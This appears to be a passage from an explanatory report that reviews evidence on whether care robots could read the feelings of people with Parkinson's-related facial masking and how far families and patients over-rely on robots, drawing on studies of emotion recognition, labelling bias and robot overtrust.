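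A facial sign of emotion needs two properties, reliability and specificity. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or bright sunlight. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry, and otherwise move their faces in other meaningful ways. By that figure, software that spotted every scowl would still miss about three-quarters of cases of anger.

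*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* used machine learning to look for a consistent link between emotions and facial movements in photographs of actors. The actors posed in response to detailed scenarios. One group of people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial patterns with moderate reliability and specificity. A second group judged the photographs, and their inferences depended on whether they also saw the scenarios.

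Other emotion researchers accept the variability but draw a milder conclusion. Some argue that finer categories would capture more of what faces express than six broad ones do. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, from September 2026, argues that only some emotions have an accompanying facial expression, with fear, anger, surprise, joy, sadness and disgust as the classic examples. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive expression, so an observer may need context to recognise them. Pride and shame appear in the body but not the face.

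The two sides are closer than their heated dispute suggests, since both give context a large role. They disagree about how much the face reveals about the classic emotions, and the actors' results partly support each side, since happiness came through moderately well but anger and sadness did not. Even on the milder view, the Georgia Tech plan to estimate a patient's shame could not rest on a camera pointed at his face. A robot that works from the face alone also lacks the scenario, whereas the wife knows that the grandchildren have just left and that her husband loves their visits.

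Masking then removes much of whatever signal there was, and it affects some expressions more than others. Wootton cites evidence that people with Parkinson's disease can copy another person's frown to some degree but have more trouble copying a smile. Many patients also smile without the movement around the eyes that marks a genuine smile, so a program that looks for that movement would mistake some real happiness for politeness. Some patients may also move their faces too little to give a program much to measure. For *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson’s disease*, a coder examined 600 video frames of each of eight patients, taken from the most expressive 20 seconds of a happy story. Excluding jaw movements and the opening of the mouth during speech, the coder found 12 kinds of muscle movement in the most expressive woman and only three in one of the men.

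### How much the rest of the behaviour gives away

Wang and Tickle-Degnen looked for visible and audible cues that indicate how a patient feels. They filmed the 96 patients during a 30-minute interview that touched on enjoyable events of the past week. Four trained raters scored a 20-second clip of each patient for smiling, gesturing, posture, loudness, talkativeness and other behaviour, without knowing how the patient had answered the questionnaire.

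More expressive patients reported more positive feeling, but the correlation was only 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 96 people, that estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.42. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that someone who compared two patients and guessed that the more expressive one felt more positive would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of the cues correlated significantly with negative feeling in the whole group.

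A machine that measured behaviour more exactly than the raters did would read patients only slightly better. The raters disagreed a good deal, and their reported reliability implies an average correlation of roughly 0.46 between any two of them, but averaging four raters removes much of that noise. If software could remove the rest, the correlation with positive feeling would rise only to about 0.27, and the picker's success rate from 58% to 59%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the weak connection between behaviour and feeling, which more exact measurement would not change.

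This calculation may underestimate how accurate a robot could be. All the patients were discussing pleasant events, so their moods probably varied less than moods do over a week, and correlations shrink when there is less variation. The questionnaire also covered the whole interview, while the raters saw only 20 seconds of it. A robot could also combine cues in ways that a single expressiveness score does not, or learn one patient's habits over months. These are reasons to test such a robot, and a developer who claims high accuracy would have to show which of them made the difference.

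### How people judge patients with masked faces

Clinic staff, like the wife, could judge the patient's emotions instead of the robot, but they have a poor record with masked faces. Tickle-Degnen, Zebrowitz and Ma (2011), in *Culture, Gender and Health Care Stigma*, asked 284 practitioners in the United States and Taiwan to judge 24 patients with Parkinson's disease from video clips. Half the patients were white Americans and half were Taiwanese. Half of each group had moderate masking, and the rest had nearly normal expression. Practitioners in both countries judged the patients with more masking to be more depressed, less sociable, less supportive of others and less mentally able.

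That result shows a difference in judgement, but the judgement could in principle be partly right, because masked patients might really be more depressed. Wootton reviews two older experiments relevant to this question. In 1987, Pentland and colleagues showed clinicians silent tapes of people with Parkinson's disease and people with heart disease. The clinicians thought worse of the Parkinson's patients' intellect, mood and personality, although measurements had found no difference between the groups. A year later, 19 speech-therapy students watched four patients with each condition and saw the Parkinson's patients as more anxious, hostile, suspicious, bored and depressed.

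It is less clear whether patients with more masking are also more depressed. In a 2016 study of 40 patients and their care partners, described by Wootton, Gunnery and colleagues found that patients who reported more difficulty showing emotion tended to have higher depression scores, with a correlation of 0.56. Wang and Tickle-Degnen, who had raters score the behaviour, found almost no correlation between expressiveness and depression (0.07). The results may differ because depressed people rate their own faces more harshly. Wang and Tickle-Degnen's sample also left out severe depression, which could have hidden a link. Either way, a still face is weak evidence that a patient is depressed.

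Knowledge of the disease helps only somewhat. In a 2004 comparison that Wootton also covers, Lyons and colleagues found that students misjudged personality especially badly as masking increased, but experts also rated the more masked patients less favourably. *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* reports that experienced professionals were less likely than novices to misjudge how neurotic a patient was. Training may have limited effect partly because people form an impression of a face within about a tenth of a second, before they can recall what they know about Parkinson's disease.

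Nearly all these experiments tested judgments of lasting traits from short clips, often with the words removed. The wife hears what her husband says and has known him for decades, so we might expect her to do much better.

Wootton interviewed nine patients and, separately, their spouses or partners. The partners had often taken the still face for a bad mood, or for a lack of care or interest. In an American study that Wootton quotes, one man recalled smiling at his wife when she could not see the smile. After he was diagnosed and treated, she cried because she had thought he no longer loved her. Few of the people Wootton interviewed had realised that masking was a symptom, so explaining it may prevent some of this misreading. The interviews can show how such mistakes happen, but nine couples are too few to establish how common they are.

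To compare relatives with the robot, we would want to know how closely relatives' proxy reports match what patients say about themselves. Gunnery and colleagues asked their 40 pairs of patients and partners a related question, which was how much difficulty the patient has in showing emotion. Patients and partners gave similar ratings on average, but the two sets of ratings had no significant correlation, so knowing one patient's answer gave little help in predicting the partner's.

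Agreement on average can therefore hide disagreement within couples. If four husbands rate their difficulty at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their wives rate it at 4, 3, 2 and 1, both groups average 2.5. Averages can mislead in the same way when people compare proxy reports of mood or pain, or a robot's weekly summaries. A wife needs a report that is accurate about her own husband, and preferably about which of his days were bad.

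Clinicians do not settle the disagreement between patients and families. In Wootton's later study of 80 patients and 58 relatives or friends, health professionals' ratings of masking from video had no significant relationship to the ratings of patients or their families. In another American study of 90 patients, the correlation between self-rated difficulty and a clinical rating was 0.22. All these figures concern the severity of masking, not the patient's mood. But if patients, families and clinicians cannot agree on how still a face is, there is little reason to assume that they would agree on what the patient feels.

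### When the patient is the one who misreads

A robot could also report the wife's feelings to her husband. It is uncertain how many patients need this help. Gray and Tickle-Degnen pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found that people with Parkinson's disease scored 0.48 standard deviations lower than healthy people at recognising emotion in faces. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient does better than about 32% of healthy people, compared with 50% for the average healthy person.

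Marneweck, Palermo and Hammond (2014), in *Discrimination and Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, found a larger gap with more demanding tests. In their first experiment, 34 patients and 32 healthy people saw two faces in quick succession, for a fifth of a second each, and chose the one that showed an emotion or showed it more strongly. In the second, 25 patients and 24 healthy people also named the emotion in a photograph. Patients scored 0.96 standard deviations lower than healthy people at naming emotions, and 1.35 to 1.74 lower at judging which of two expressions was stronger.

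The gap in naming emotions was much larger among patients with more severe movement symptoms. It was 0.29 for the eight patients with milder symptoms, so the average member of that group would do better than about 39% of healthy people. For the 17 with more severe symptoms it was 1.51, so their average member would do better than about 7%. Some patients did as well as the best healthy participants. A diagnosis alone is therefore a poor reason to give a patient a device that interprets his wife's emotions.

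Marneweck and colleagues also tested a possible explanation called embodied simulation, the theory that people recognise an expression partly by reproducing it, visibly or not, in their own facial movements. If so, a stiff face would make it harder to recognise other people's emotions. Patients who made more mistakes when copying facial movements did recognise emotion less well, with correlations of about −0.5 and −0.6 in the two experiments after allowing for age and severity. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because damage to one part of the brain could impair both abilities. The patients were also worse at remembering unfamiliar faces, so part of their difficulty may be with seeing faces rather than reading emotion.

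Later studies have had mixed results. *Social cognition in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 systematic review, counts 32 studies that found an overall impairment in identifying facial emotion and 36 that found none. (It gives the total as 60, so either some studies are in both groups or the count is wrong.) Studies that found an impairment tended to have larger samples and patients with longer, more severe illness. In 29 reports, or 91% of those that gave separate scores, patients on medication recognised happy faces as well as healthy people did. A husband with Parkinson's is therefore less likely to need the robot when his wife is smiling than when she is frightened or annoyed.

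Most of these experiments used photographs of strangers. Derya, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Facial Expression Processing Is Not Affected by Parkinson’s Disease*, used moving faces that showed everyday conversational expressions as well as emotional ones. They compared 20 patients with Parkinson's, 20 healthy people of similar age and 20 younger adults, and attributed the differences they found to age, not the disease. The test was more lifelike but small. About two times in three, a simple comparison of two groups of 20 would miss a gap as large as the one Gray and Tickle-Degnen found.

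A robot helping in this direction has an easier task in one way, because the wife's face moves normally. But Barrett's objection still applies, and the robot would have to read her better than a husband who has watched her for 40 years.

### What face-reading software has measured

*Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, a 2026 review, reports the accuracy of two ways to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. A program that analysed faces on video reached 78.3%, and an expert assessment of facial masking reached 75.9%, a narrow difference of two or three people in every hundred. This isn't the comparison the wife wants, because both methods were tested on diagnosis and not on reading feelings.

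| Where the result appears | What the software had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, first study | Tell patients from healthy people on video | 78.3% correct, against 75.9% for expert assessment |
| The same review, second study | Tell people with the disease from people without it | 87.9% correct, then 80.3% and 85.3% in two separate groups |
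| *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson’s Disease* | Diagnose the disease from the size of facial expressions | F1 score of 99% |
| *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients* | Measure how often, how long and how strongly the face moved | Detected differences between patients and healthy people in a small sample |

*AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2025 systematic review, reports the highest figure. An F1 score combines the share of flagged people who have the disease with the share of people with the disease whom the program flags. In the second study, the figure fell from 87.9% to 80.3% when the program was tested on a new group of people. That drop is a more useful guide to what a family might expect from any such system.

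These programs may well measure masking itself better than clinicians do. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* (September 2026) points out that the standard clinical scale depends on judgement, that raters differ substantially, and that the scale handles very mild and very severe cases poorly. Software applies the same measurement each time. *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients* claimed in 2014 that automatic coding of 11 facial movements assessed the amount of movement in the face more accurately than observers' ratings did.

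An excellent program of this kind would report to the wife that her husband's face is moving less than it did last month. Even if it were right every time, its reports wouldn't show whether he enjoyed the afternoon. If a manufacturer quoted that accuracy in an advertisement for a robot that reports moods, it would mislead buyers even though the number was true.

The Tufts text classifier came closer to measuring emotion, but its correct answers reflected the interviewer's question rather than the patient's feelings. Developers of multimodal language models would still have to test them on patients with facial masking and compare the results with those patients' own accounts of their feelings.

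Other conditions allow different tests. A verbal autistic adult can say whether the robot has read him correctly, which can expose a program trained on people whose facial expressions differ from his. For patients with advanced dementia or no means of signalling, developers must rely on the judgement of relatives or nurses, perhaps along with bodily signals. If a nurse's label defines the right answer, the robot is counted wrong whenever it disagrees with her, so it can at best equal her. Showing that it detects such a patient's distress more accurately than she does would require independent evidence, such as the behaviour it flagged as pain stopping after a painkiller. Even that evidence would be indirect, because a drug can calm a person without relieving pain.

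### Are machines free of social bias?

The Georgia Tech and Tufts team argued that a machine would lack the automatic social biases that lead people to misjudge masked faces. This is partly right, because a camera has no social reaction to an unsmiling face, but a program trained on human labels can learn the bias in them. If practitioners mistakenly label masked patients as gloomy, a program that predicts those labels perfectly will make the same mistake, and its designers will count each of these errors as a correct prediction.

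The same labels would carry other prejudices. In the study by Tickle-Degnen and colleagues, masking counted more heavily against women than men, particularly American women. Wootton attributes this to Western societies expecting women to be more expressive, so that a woman with a still face departs further from what people expect. Masking also lowered American practitioners' view of a patient's sociability more than it lowered Taiwanese practitioners' view, while the reverse was true for mental ability. A company could therefore use the same videos to build robots that judge patients differently, depending on the country where it hired its labellers.

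Using self-reported feelings as labels would remove the labellers' prejudice, but not every difference between groups. Among the 26 women in Wang and Tickle-Degnen's study, those who smiled and laughed more tended to report more positive and more negative feeling. Among the 70 men, smiling was only weakly related to either. A rule such as "more smiling means a better mood" treats everyone alike, but it would tend to mistake a distressed woman's smile for happiness. Wang and Tickle-Degnen advise reading women's smiles as a sign of how strong a feeling is, not which feeling it is. The evidence for this is thin, because the link between smiling and negative feeling in women fell just short of statistical significance. They also found a sex difference in how confident expression related to negative feeling, but it disappeared when they removed one man with extreme scores.

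An overall figure can hide such errors. In a sample with the same 70 men and 26 women, a program that was right about 85% of the men and 60% of the women would be 78% accurate overall. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not know that a woman's family would be relying on a program that is wrong about 40% of women.

Skin colour, language and age raise the same question, and a developer can answer it only by testing enough people in each group. Ninety-four of Wang and Tickle-Degnen's 96 patients were white, so their results can tell us almost nothing about how well the same cues would work for anyone else. The interviews took place in the United States, and loudness, gesture and talkativeness may mean different things elsewhere. A robot's makers have to show that it is unbiased by comparing its readings with patients' own reports in each group.

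### What a fair comparison would need

To answer this question, researchers would need to have a robot, a relative and a clinician judge the same patients at the same moments, and score them all against the same standard. Each existing study does only part of this. The comparison of 78.3% with 75.9% is between software and experts, but it concerns diagnosis rather than emotion. Wang and Tickle-Degnen had recordings of patients' behaviour and the patients' own reports of their feelings, but they did not test a machine, and their raters described the behaviour without judging the feelings behind it. Tickle-Degnen and colleagues asked practitioners for judgements, but not about what a patient was feeling at a given moment. Together, these studies give good reason to doubt that people read patients accurately, but they don't measure whether a robot would do better.

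The setting also affects the comparison. In a 2004 study that Wootton describes, Simons and colleagues filmed people with Parkinson's disease talking to a researcher and then, without their knowledge, talking to their spouses. The patients were more expressive with the researcher. A robot that passed its tests in a laboratory, with a friendly interviewer asking about happy memories, would have a less expressive face to read at home. A spouse has only ever had that less expressive face to read, so a laboratory comparison would favor the robot and the clinicians over the spouse.

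A suitable study might prompt patients at random times over several weeks at home to record privately how they felt. The patient's spouse and the robot would each judge the same moment before seeing anyone else's answer, and a clinician would judge it from a recording. Researchers would report errors about good and bad moments separately, break down the results by sex and level of masking, and check whether the spouse, robot and clinician each did better than always guessing "content". They would also have to test the robot on patients whose data it was not trained on.

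Such a study can include only people who can still describe their feelings. Following some of them as the illness advances would show whether the robot stays accurate for as long as they can answer. After that, its earlier record becomes less and less reliable as a guide, because the patient's face, voice and perhaps emotions have changed since anyone could check the robot's reports against the patient's own.

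The study should also test how accurate the wife would be if she asked her husband how he feels and believed his answer. His answer may differ from his private record, since he may want to spare her worry or keep something to himself. The robot would add to her knowledge only when its reading was closer to the private record than his answer was, and those may be the moments he least wants it to report.

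## Do people rely on care robots more than they should?

Even an accurate robot would help the wife only if she accepted its reports when they were right and set them aside when they were wrong. Experiments with other kinds of robot suggest that people find it harder to set aside a robot's errors. Volunteers have followed a robot that had just lost its way in front of them, and have cut back their checks on a machine that later broke down. But several of these experiments recorded only whether people followed a robot, not whether following it was a mistake. None of the experiments had a robot report a feeling to someone who could accept or reject the report, so they apply to emotion reports only by analogy.

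### Wrong reports followed, right reports rejected

We can tell whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little by measuring the share of its wrong outputs they follow and the share of its right outputs they reject. Suppose the robot makes 100 reports about the husband, each either "content" or "low", and 80 are right. When the wife rejects a report, she believes the opposite. Three ways of using the robot would give these results.

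| The wife's habit | Right reports rejected (of 80) | Wrong reports followed (of 20) | Reports accepted | Times she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Accepts 70 reports at random | 24 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Accepts 70 reports with good judgement | 12 | 2 | 70 | 86 |

A researcher who counted only how often people accepted the robot's reports would see no difference between the second and third habits. The table also shows that doubting reports helps only when most of the doubted reports are wrong. A wife who accepts every report accepts all of the robot's mistakes, but she is right more often than one who doubts at random.

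Whether someone relies too much on a robot therefore depends on what else they could have done, not only on whether they followed a wrong report. If the wife can judge only from her husband's masked face, accepting every report may be her best policy. If he can tell her how he feels, and his answers are right 95% of the time, accepting every report leads to 15 fewer correct judgements in every 100 than relying on his answers would.

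Skitka could measure over-reliance cleanly in her flying task because the students had accurate gauges and she knew which of the aid's instructions were wrong. An experimenter can also put deliberate errors in a pill schedule, but to put one in a robot's report of emotion, the experimenter would first have to know what the patient felt.

### What a trust questionnaire adds

It is easier to ask people how much they trust a robot. In one questionnaire, the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, people rate how well descriptions such as "reliable", "predictable" and "someone you can count on" fit the robot. Malle and Ullman developed it by cutting 62 items to 32 and then 16, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction. The entry lists the scale's reliability as reported by Malle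 and Ullman, which usually means that people who agree with one item tend to agree with related ones. It lists no test of validity, which would show whether the scale measures trust, for example by checking whether high scorers go on to follow the robot.

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark and colleagues examined whether people think the items on trust questionnaires apply to robots. Participants marked some items as not applicable, either to the robot in question or to robots in general. How often they did so varied with the scenario, even though an opinion about robots in general shouldn't depend on the scenario.

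Overall trust scores were robust to these answers, which is reassuring for comparing group averages. One person's score in the middle of the scale is harder to interpret. It may come from someone who trusts the robot moderately, or from someone who thinks a machine cannot be benevolent and found no answer that fit that view.

The word "trust" also covers two attitudes, and a person can have one without the other. In *Trust*, a survey of recent experiments, Law and Scheutz (2019) separate performance-based trust, which concerns how well the robot does its job, from relation-based trust, which concerns the robot as a social partner. The wife might feel comfortable having the robot in the family and still doubt that it can read her husband's emotions. Researchers also disagree about whether robots need their own trust measures. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert see no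 compelling reason to prefer one measure for a particular type of agent without evidence that favours it.

### When the robot contradicts the user's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a disagreement between a home robot and a person. They recruited 187 people online and excluded eight who did not finish and three who failed attention checks, leaving 176. Each participant watched one of four videos of a scripted conversation, shown from a fictional user's point of view. The robot was a Furhat, with a humanlike head and face, and its job was to manage a whole family's health.

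In the video, the user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to add it to the training record. The robot adds it, then says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the medication time as 5 pm.

The four videos combined two levels of transparency with two levels of sociability. A highly transparent robot answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and system records, while a less transparent one gave the time without explaining it. A highly sociable robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured as it spoke. A less sociable one gave only the necessary information.

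Participants then put themselves in the user's place and decided when to take the medication. The robot's time was chosen by 113 of them and the remembered time by 53. One person would not have taken the medication, and nine gave some other answer. Among the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

Neither transparency nor sociability had a statistically significant effect on this choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision was independent of both, but their figures are too imprecise to show this. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the more transparent robot and 73% the less transparent one, while 74% followed the sociable robot and 62% the less sociable one. With groups of this size, each true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 25 percentage points.

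Transparency clearly did change how people explained the disagreement. The table shows the four most common explanations, how often people gave each one at each level of transparency, and how many of those people took the medication at the robot's time.

| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Low transparency | High transparency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50.0% | 21.6% | 55 of 63 (87%) |
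| Something was wrong with the robot | 20.5% | 19.3% | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Someone else changed the information | 4.5% | 35.2% | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| The clocks had changed | 12.5% | 5.7% | 10 of 16 (63%) |

The longer explanation mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, which gave participants a specific reason to suspect a partner or child. The share who suspected the robot hardly changed. Participants seem to have relied on this clue, and a different explanation might have led them to suspect someone or something else.

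These explanations also suggest that transparency may have affected some decisions after all. If people who gave the same explanation had followed the robot equally often in both groups, the shift in explanations alone would have lowered the share who followed it from about 72% to 57%. The actual shares, counting every participant, were 69% and 59%. However, the questionnaire asked for the decision before the reason, so some participants may have picked a reason to fit that decision.

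Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust, and their best evidence is the 28 people who suspected a fault or another person's interference but followed the robot anyway. Those people may have been reluctant to think it through, as the researchers suggest. They may also have judged that taking a tablet an hour early was safer than taking it late.

The video gave participants no evidence that the robot was wrong. A stored schedule may well be more accurate than someone's memory, so many of the 113 could have been making a sensible choice. We cannot calculate either of the two shares that would reveal over-reliance from this study. Participants had also watched a stranger remember 5 pm, and people may defend a memory more firmly when it is their own and they are about to swallow the tablet.

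The study also offers a rare comparison between a trust questionnaire and a decision. On the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, which runs from 0 to 7, people who followed the robot rated its performance 4.68 on average, and those who followed the user's memory rated it 4.25. The difference was not significant. If someone picked one person from each group and guessed that the one with the higher score had followed the robot, they would be right about 58% of the time, so the scores were of little use in predicting what people did.

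For emotion reports, the most worrying figure is the 50% who blamed the user when the robot gave no explanation. If the robot reports that the husband is worried and he says he is fine, a wife who reasons as they did will conclude that he is hiding something or doesn't know how he feels. The user in the video could check the prescription, but the closest thing the wife has to check is her husband's answer, which she would already have dismissed.

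### How checking fades

A wife with a new robot might test every report at first. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (*The Development of Overtrust*, 2021) simulated what can happen next. They asked 110 people, mainly students or people with an academic background, to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the cat had been fed and call for help if it hadn't. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

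| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Checking every second day would have saved them, and participants checked almost that often in the first week.

Participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked. By the end of the third week, the average participant had seen about eight successful feedings, yet trust was still rising. Eight successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed on 31% of days, independently each day, would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20.

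The wife could easily fall into the same habit. If she accepts a report of "content" without asking, she doesn't find out whether it was right, but an uneventful evening may seem to confirm it.

Ullrich and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. Before the trip, half the participants watched a video in which the robot prepared the food badly, and the other half watched it succeed. Some read enthusiastic customer reviews and others read disappointed ones. At the start, trust was much lower among participants who had seen the robot fail, averaging 3.5 compared with 6.5 for the others. After a week, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor the reviews had a significant effect on how often people checked or on whether the cat survived. Families who read about a robot's weaknesses in the manual may lose their caution just as quickly.

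The researchers designed this scenario to produce overtrust by making checking tedious and placing the failure after a long run of success, so the 58% death rate is not an estimate of how often people neglect real checks. The same behaviour would have looked sensible if the robot had never failed.

Still, their explanation of how overtrust develops fits emotion reports well. Designers test a machine for ordinary conditions, people see it succeed repeatedly in those conditions, and they then trust it in unusual ones too. The weekly summaries modelled on the Tufts topic detector would lead people to the same mistake, because the summaries were badly wrong only in the bad week.

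### Following a robot that has just failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot minutes after seeing it make mistakes. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes how a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. In some cases it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

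*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. (The institute counts 42 volunteers, which probably includes people in smaller follow-up experiments.) Thirteen is a small sample, but if fewer than about 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing it fail, there would be less than one chance in 20 that all 13 would do so.

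However, the robot pointed to an exit, so following it was not obviously dangerous. The follow-up experiments provide clearer evidence of overreliance. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, participants began to question it, but some still went where it pointed, even towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suspect that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they raised. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Ullrich and colleagues add that a robot may let people share the blame for a bad outcome.

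In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. People can therefore choose differently in front of a screen than beside a real machine, and Wang's online experiment could have underestimated how many would follow a robot at home. But the wife usually doesn't have to decide with a smoke alarm sounding, so the evacuation is more relevant when she gets an alert at work that her husband is in severe distress.

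People may also plan to rely on a robot before they have seen what it can do. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames worn to help with walking. More than 62% would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations with such a device, although designers may not have built it for those situations. Fifty-nine parents expected their child to try running in it, and 27 expected their child to try climbing.

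The team interprets these answers as signs of overtrust, but the question concerned the child's judgement as well as the machine. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited through Facebook groups and three-quarters of the parents reported that their child had already used an exoskeleton. When the team later surveyed 78 clinicians, more than half were concerned that a child might not use the device safely outside the clinic. The disagreement suggests that parents or clinicians are misjudging the risk, but a survey of opinions cannot show which group is wrong.

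In *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, from the same project, Borenstein and colleagues define overtrust as accepting a risk because one believes that a robot can do something it cannot, or that it will reduce the risk more than it actually will. The wife would make the first mistake if she thought a robot that sorts sentences into cheerful and gloomy could detect depression. She would make the second if she left her husband alone for longer because she expected an alert whenever he was upset.

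### Does a robot that seems to understand feelings earn more trust?

When a robot reports an emotion, its sympathetic manner can look like evidence that it recognizes emotions well, which is what the wife needs to judge. A warm voice has no obvious bearing on whether a pill reminder comes at the right time.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of sociable and less sociable robots is a partial test, since both kinds made the same claim about the medication. The sociable robot led by 74% to 62%, as we would expect if warmth increased reliance without improving accuracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the five kinds of trust measured by the questionnaire, including benevolence, differed significantly between the four versions of the robot. The sociable robot also combined empathy with greetings, gestures and a memory for past conversations, so even a firm result would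 not have isolated the effect of empathy.

People can give a robot's health monitoring good ratings even when the robot cannot monitor health. In a small study, *Enhancing Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare* (Raju, 2025), eight students watched videos of a simulated Nao robot touching an older person's hand to check their health. The program picked a 1 or a 0 at random. For a 1, the robot showed green lights and raised its arms, and for a 0 it showed red lights and put its arms to its head. The students gave the monitoring good ratings and judged the lights more accurate than the gestures, although random numbers determined both.

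The students had no way to discover this, so their ratings do not show carelessness. The result shows that a good rating can be worthless as evidence of accuracy. Similarly, 41% of viewers saw a connection in the Tufts robot's random gestures. Raju also links longer interactions with higher trust and perceived empathy, but a study of eight students watching two videos cannot establish that link.

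Other research suggests that a robot's warmth does not always make up for a mistake people can see. Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, review a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved benevolently and touched them, but their trust fell significantly when it made a medication error.

A second study in the same review suggests another reason people may trust a robot more than its accuracy justifies. When a robot gave older adults only information about food supplements, they trusted it less for advice about medicines. When it recommended supplements, they continued to trust its recommendations of medicines for more severe conditions. Masala and Giorgi suggest that making recommendations may make a robot seem more expert. If so, the wife might trust a robot more when it says "He is low, so sit with him" than when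 it says "He has spoken little today", although the second statement is far easier to get right.

### Reluctance, and trust that falls after mistakes

Some people are not inclined to trust robots too much. In *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys?*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2015) tested how people with Parkinson's disease respond to a robot interviewer. A Nao robot asked each person half of a standard questionnaire about health and quality of life, and a trained human interviewer asked the other half. A hidden researcher operated the robot, and the human interviewer kept almost entirely to phrases that the robot could also speak.

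The patients accepted the robot but preferred the human. On a five-point scale, they rated their emotional bond with the robot at 3.87 and with the human at 4.78. They also rated the robot lower on building rapport (3.79 against 4.45) and reported a somewhat better mood with the human. The paper gives the p-value for the mood difference as .10, but its test statistic implies about .01. Nine of the 13 patients gave the robot the lowest possible score for creepiness, and on average they felt no more embarrassed with it than with the human. Briggs and colleagues conclude that the robot matched the human at preserving dignity, but 13 people are too few to show that two interviewers are equally good.

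The team had started with 17 patients but excluded the four interviews in which the robot malfunctioned. This was reasonable for a study of acceptance, but it removed the people who could have shown how patients react when a robot fails.

The questionnaires measured mood and rapport rather than trust or reliance, and the patients were giving information, not deciding whether to act on it. The findings are more relevant to whether the husband would answer a robot's questions than to whether his wife would believe its reports. Software that judges mood by how much a patient talks could also assess the same person quite differently depending on whether a human or a robot asks the questions. During the questionnaire, one patient spoke 81 times to the human and six times to the robot, while another spoke four times to the human and 16 times to the robot.

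Care staff may rely on robots too little for practical reasons. Masala and Giorgi note that carers who are short of time may see a robot as one more responsibility that requires training and unfamiliar routines. Older people can find complex controls frustrating. A nurse who ignores an accurate alert because she has no time to open the system is under-relying on the robot, but better accuracy figures would not change her behaviour.

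Trust that falls after mistakes is stronger evidence that people can adjust to a robot's accuracy. Trust fell after the medication error, and from 7.8 to 3.4 when the cat owners learned of the missed feedings. In the evacuation, however, people followed the robot even though they had seen it lose its way. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since a person can give a robot a low trust score and still follow its directions. They may also depend on whether people connect an earlier mistake with their current decision. Once there was smoke, people apparently disregarded the fact that the robot had got lost on the way to a conference room, but they did not disregard an obvious error during the emergency.

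Errors in emotion reports are seldom obvious, so the wife may go on trusting the robot after a wrong report. She may also lose trust after a correct one, if the robot reports "content" while her husband's face looks gloomy. After a few months of this, she might accept only the reports that agree with his face and ignore the ones that could have corrected her.

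## What has gone wrong when health care relied on machines or go-betweens?

The wife has no training in reading masked faces, and nobody can tell her afterwards whether the robot was right. Doctors who use diagnostic software can judge it better, because they know the subject and a biopsy or a scan often shows later whether the software was right. Yet many doctors followed wrong advice when researchers gave it to them.

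In an older health care case, helpers typed messages that families took to be the words of their disabled relatives, and for a time nobody checked who was composing the messages.

### Doctors given wrong advice

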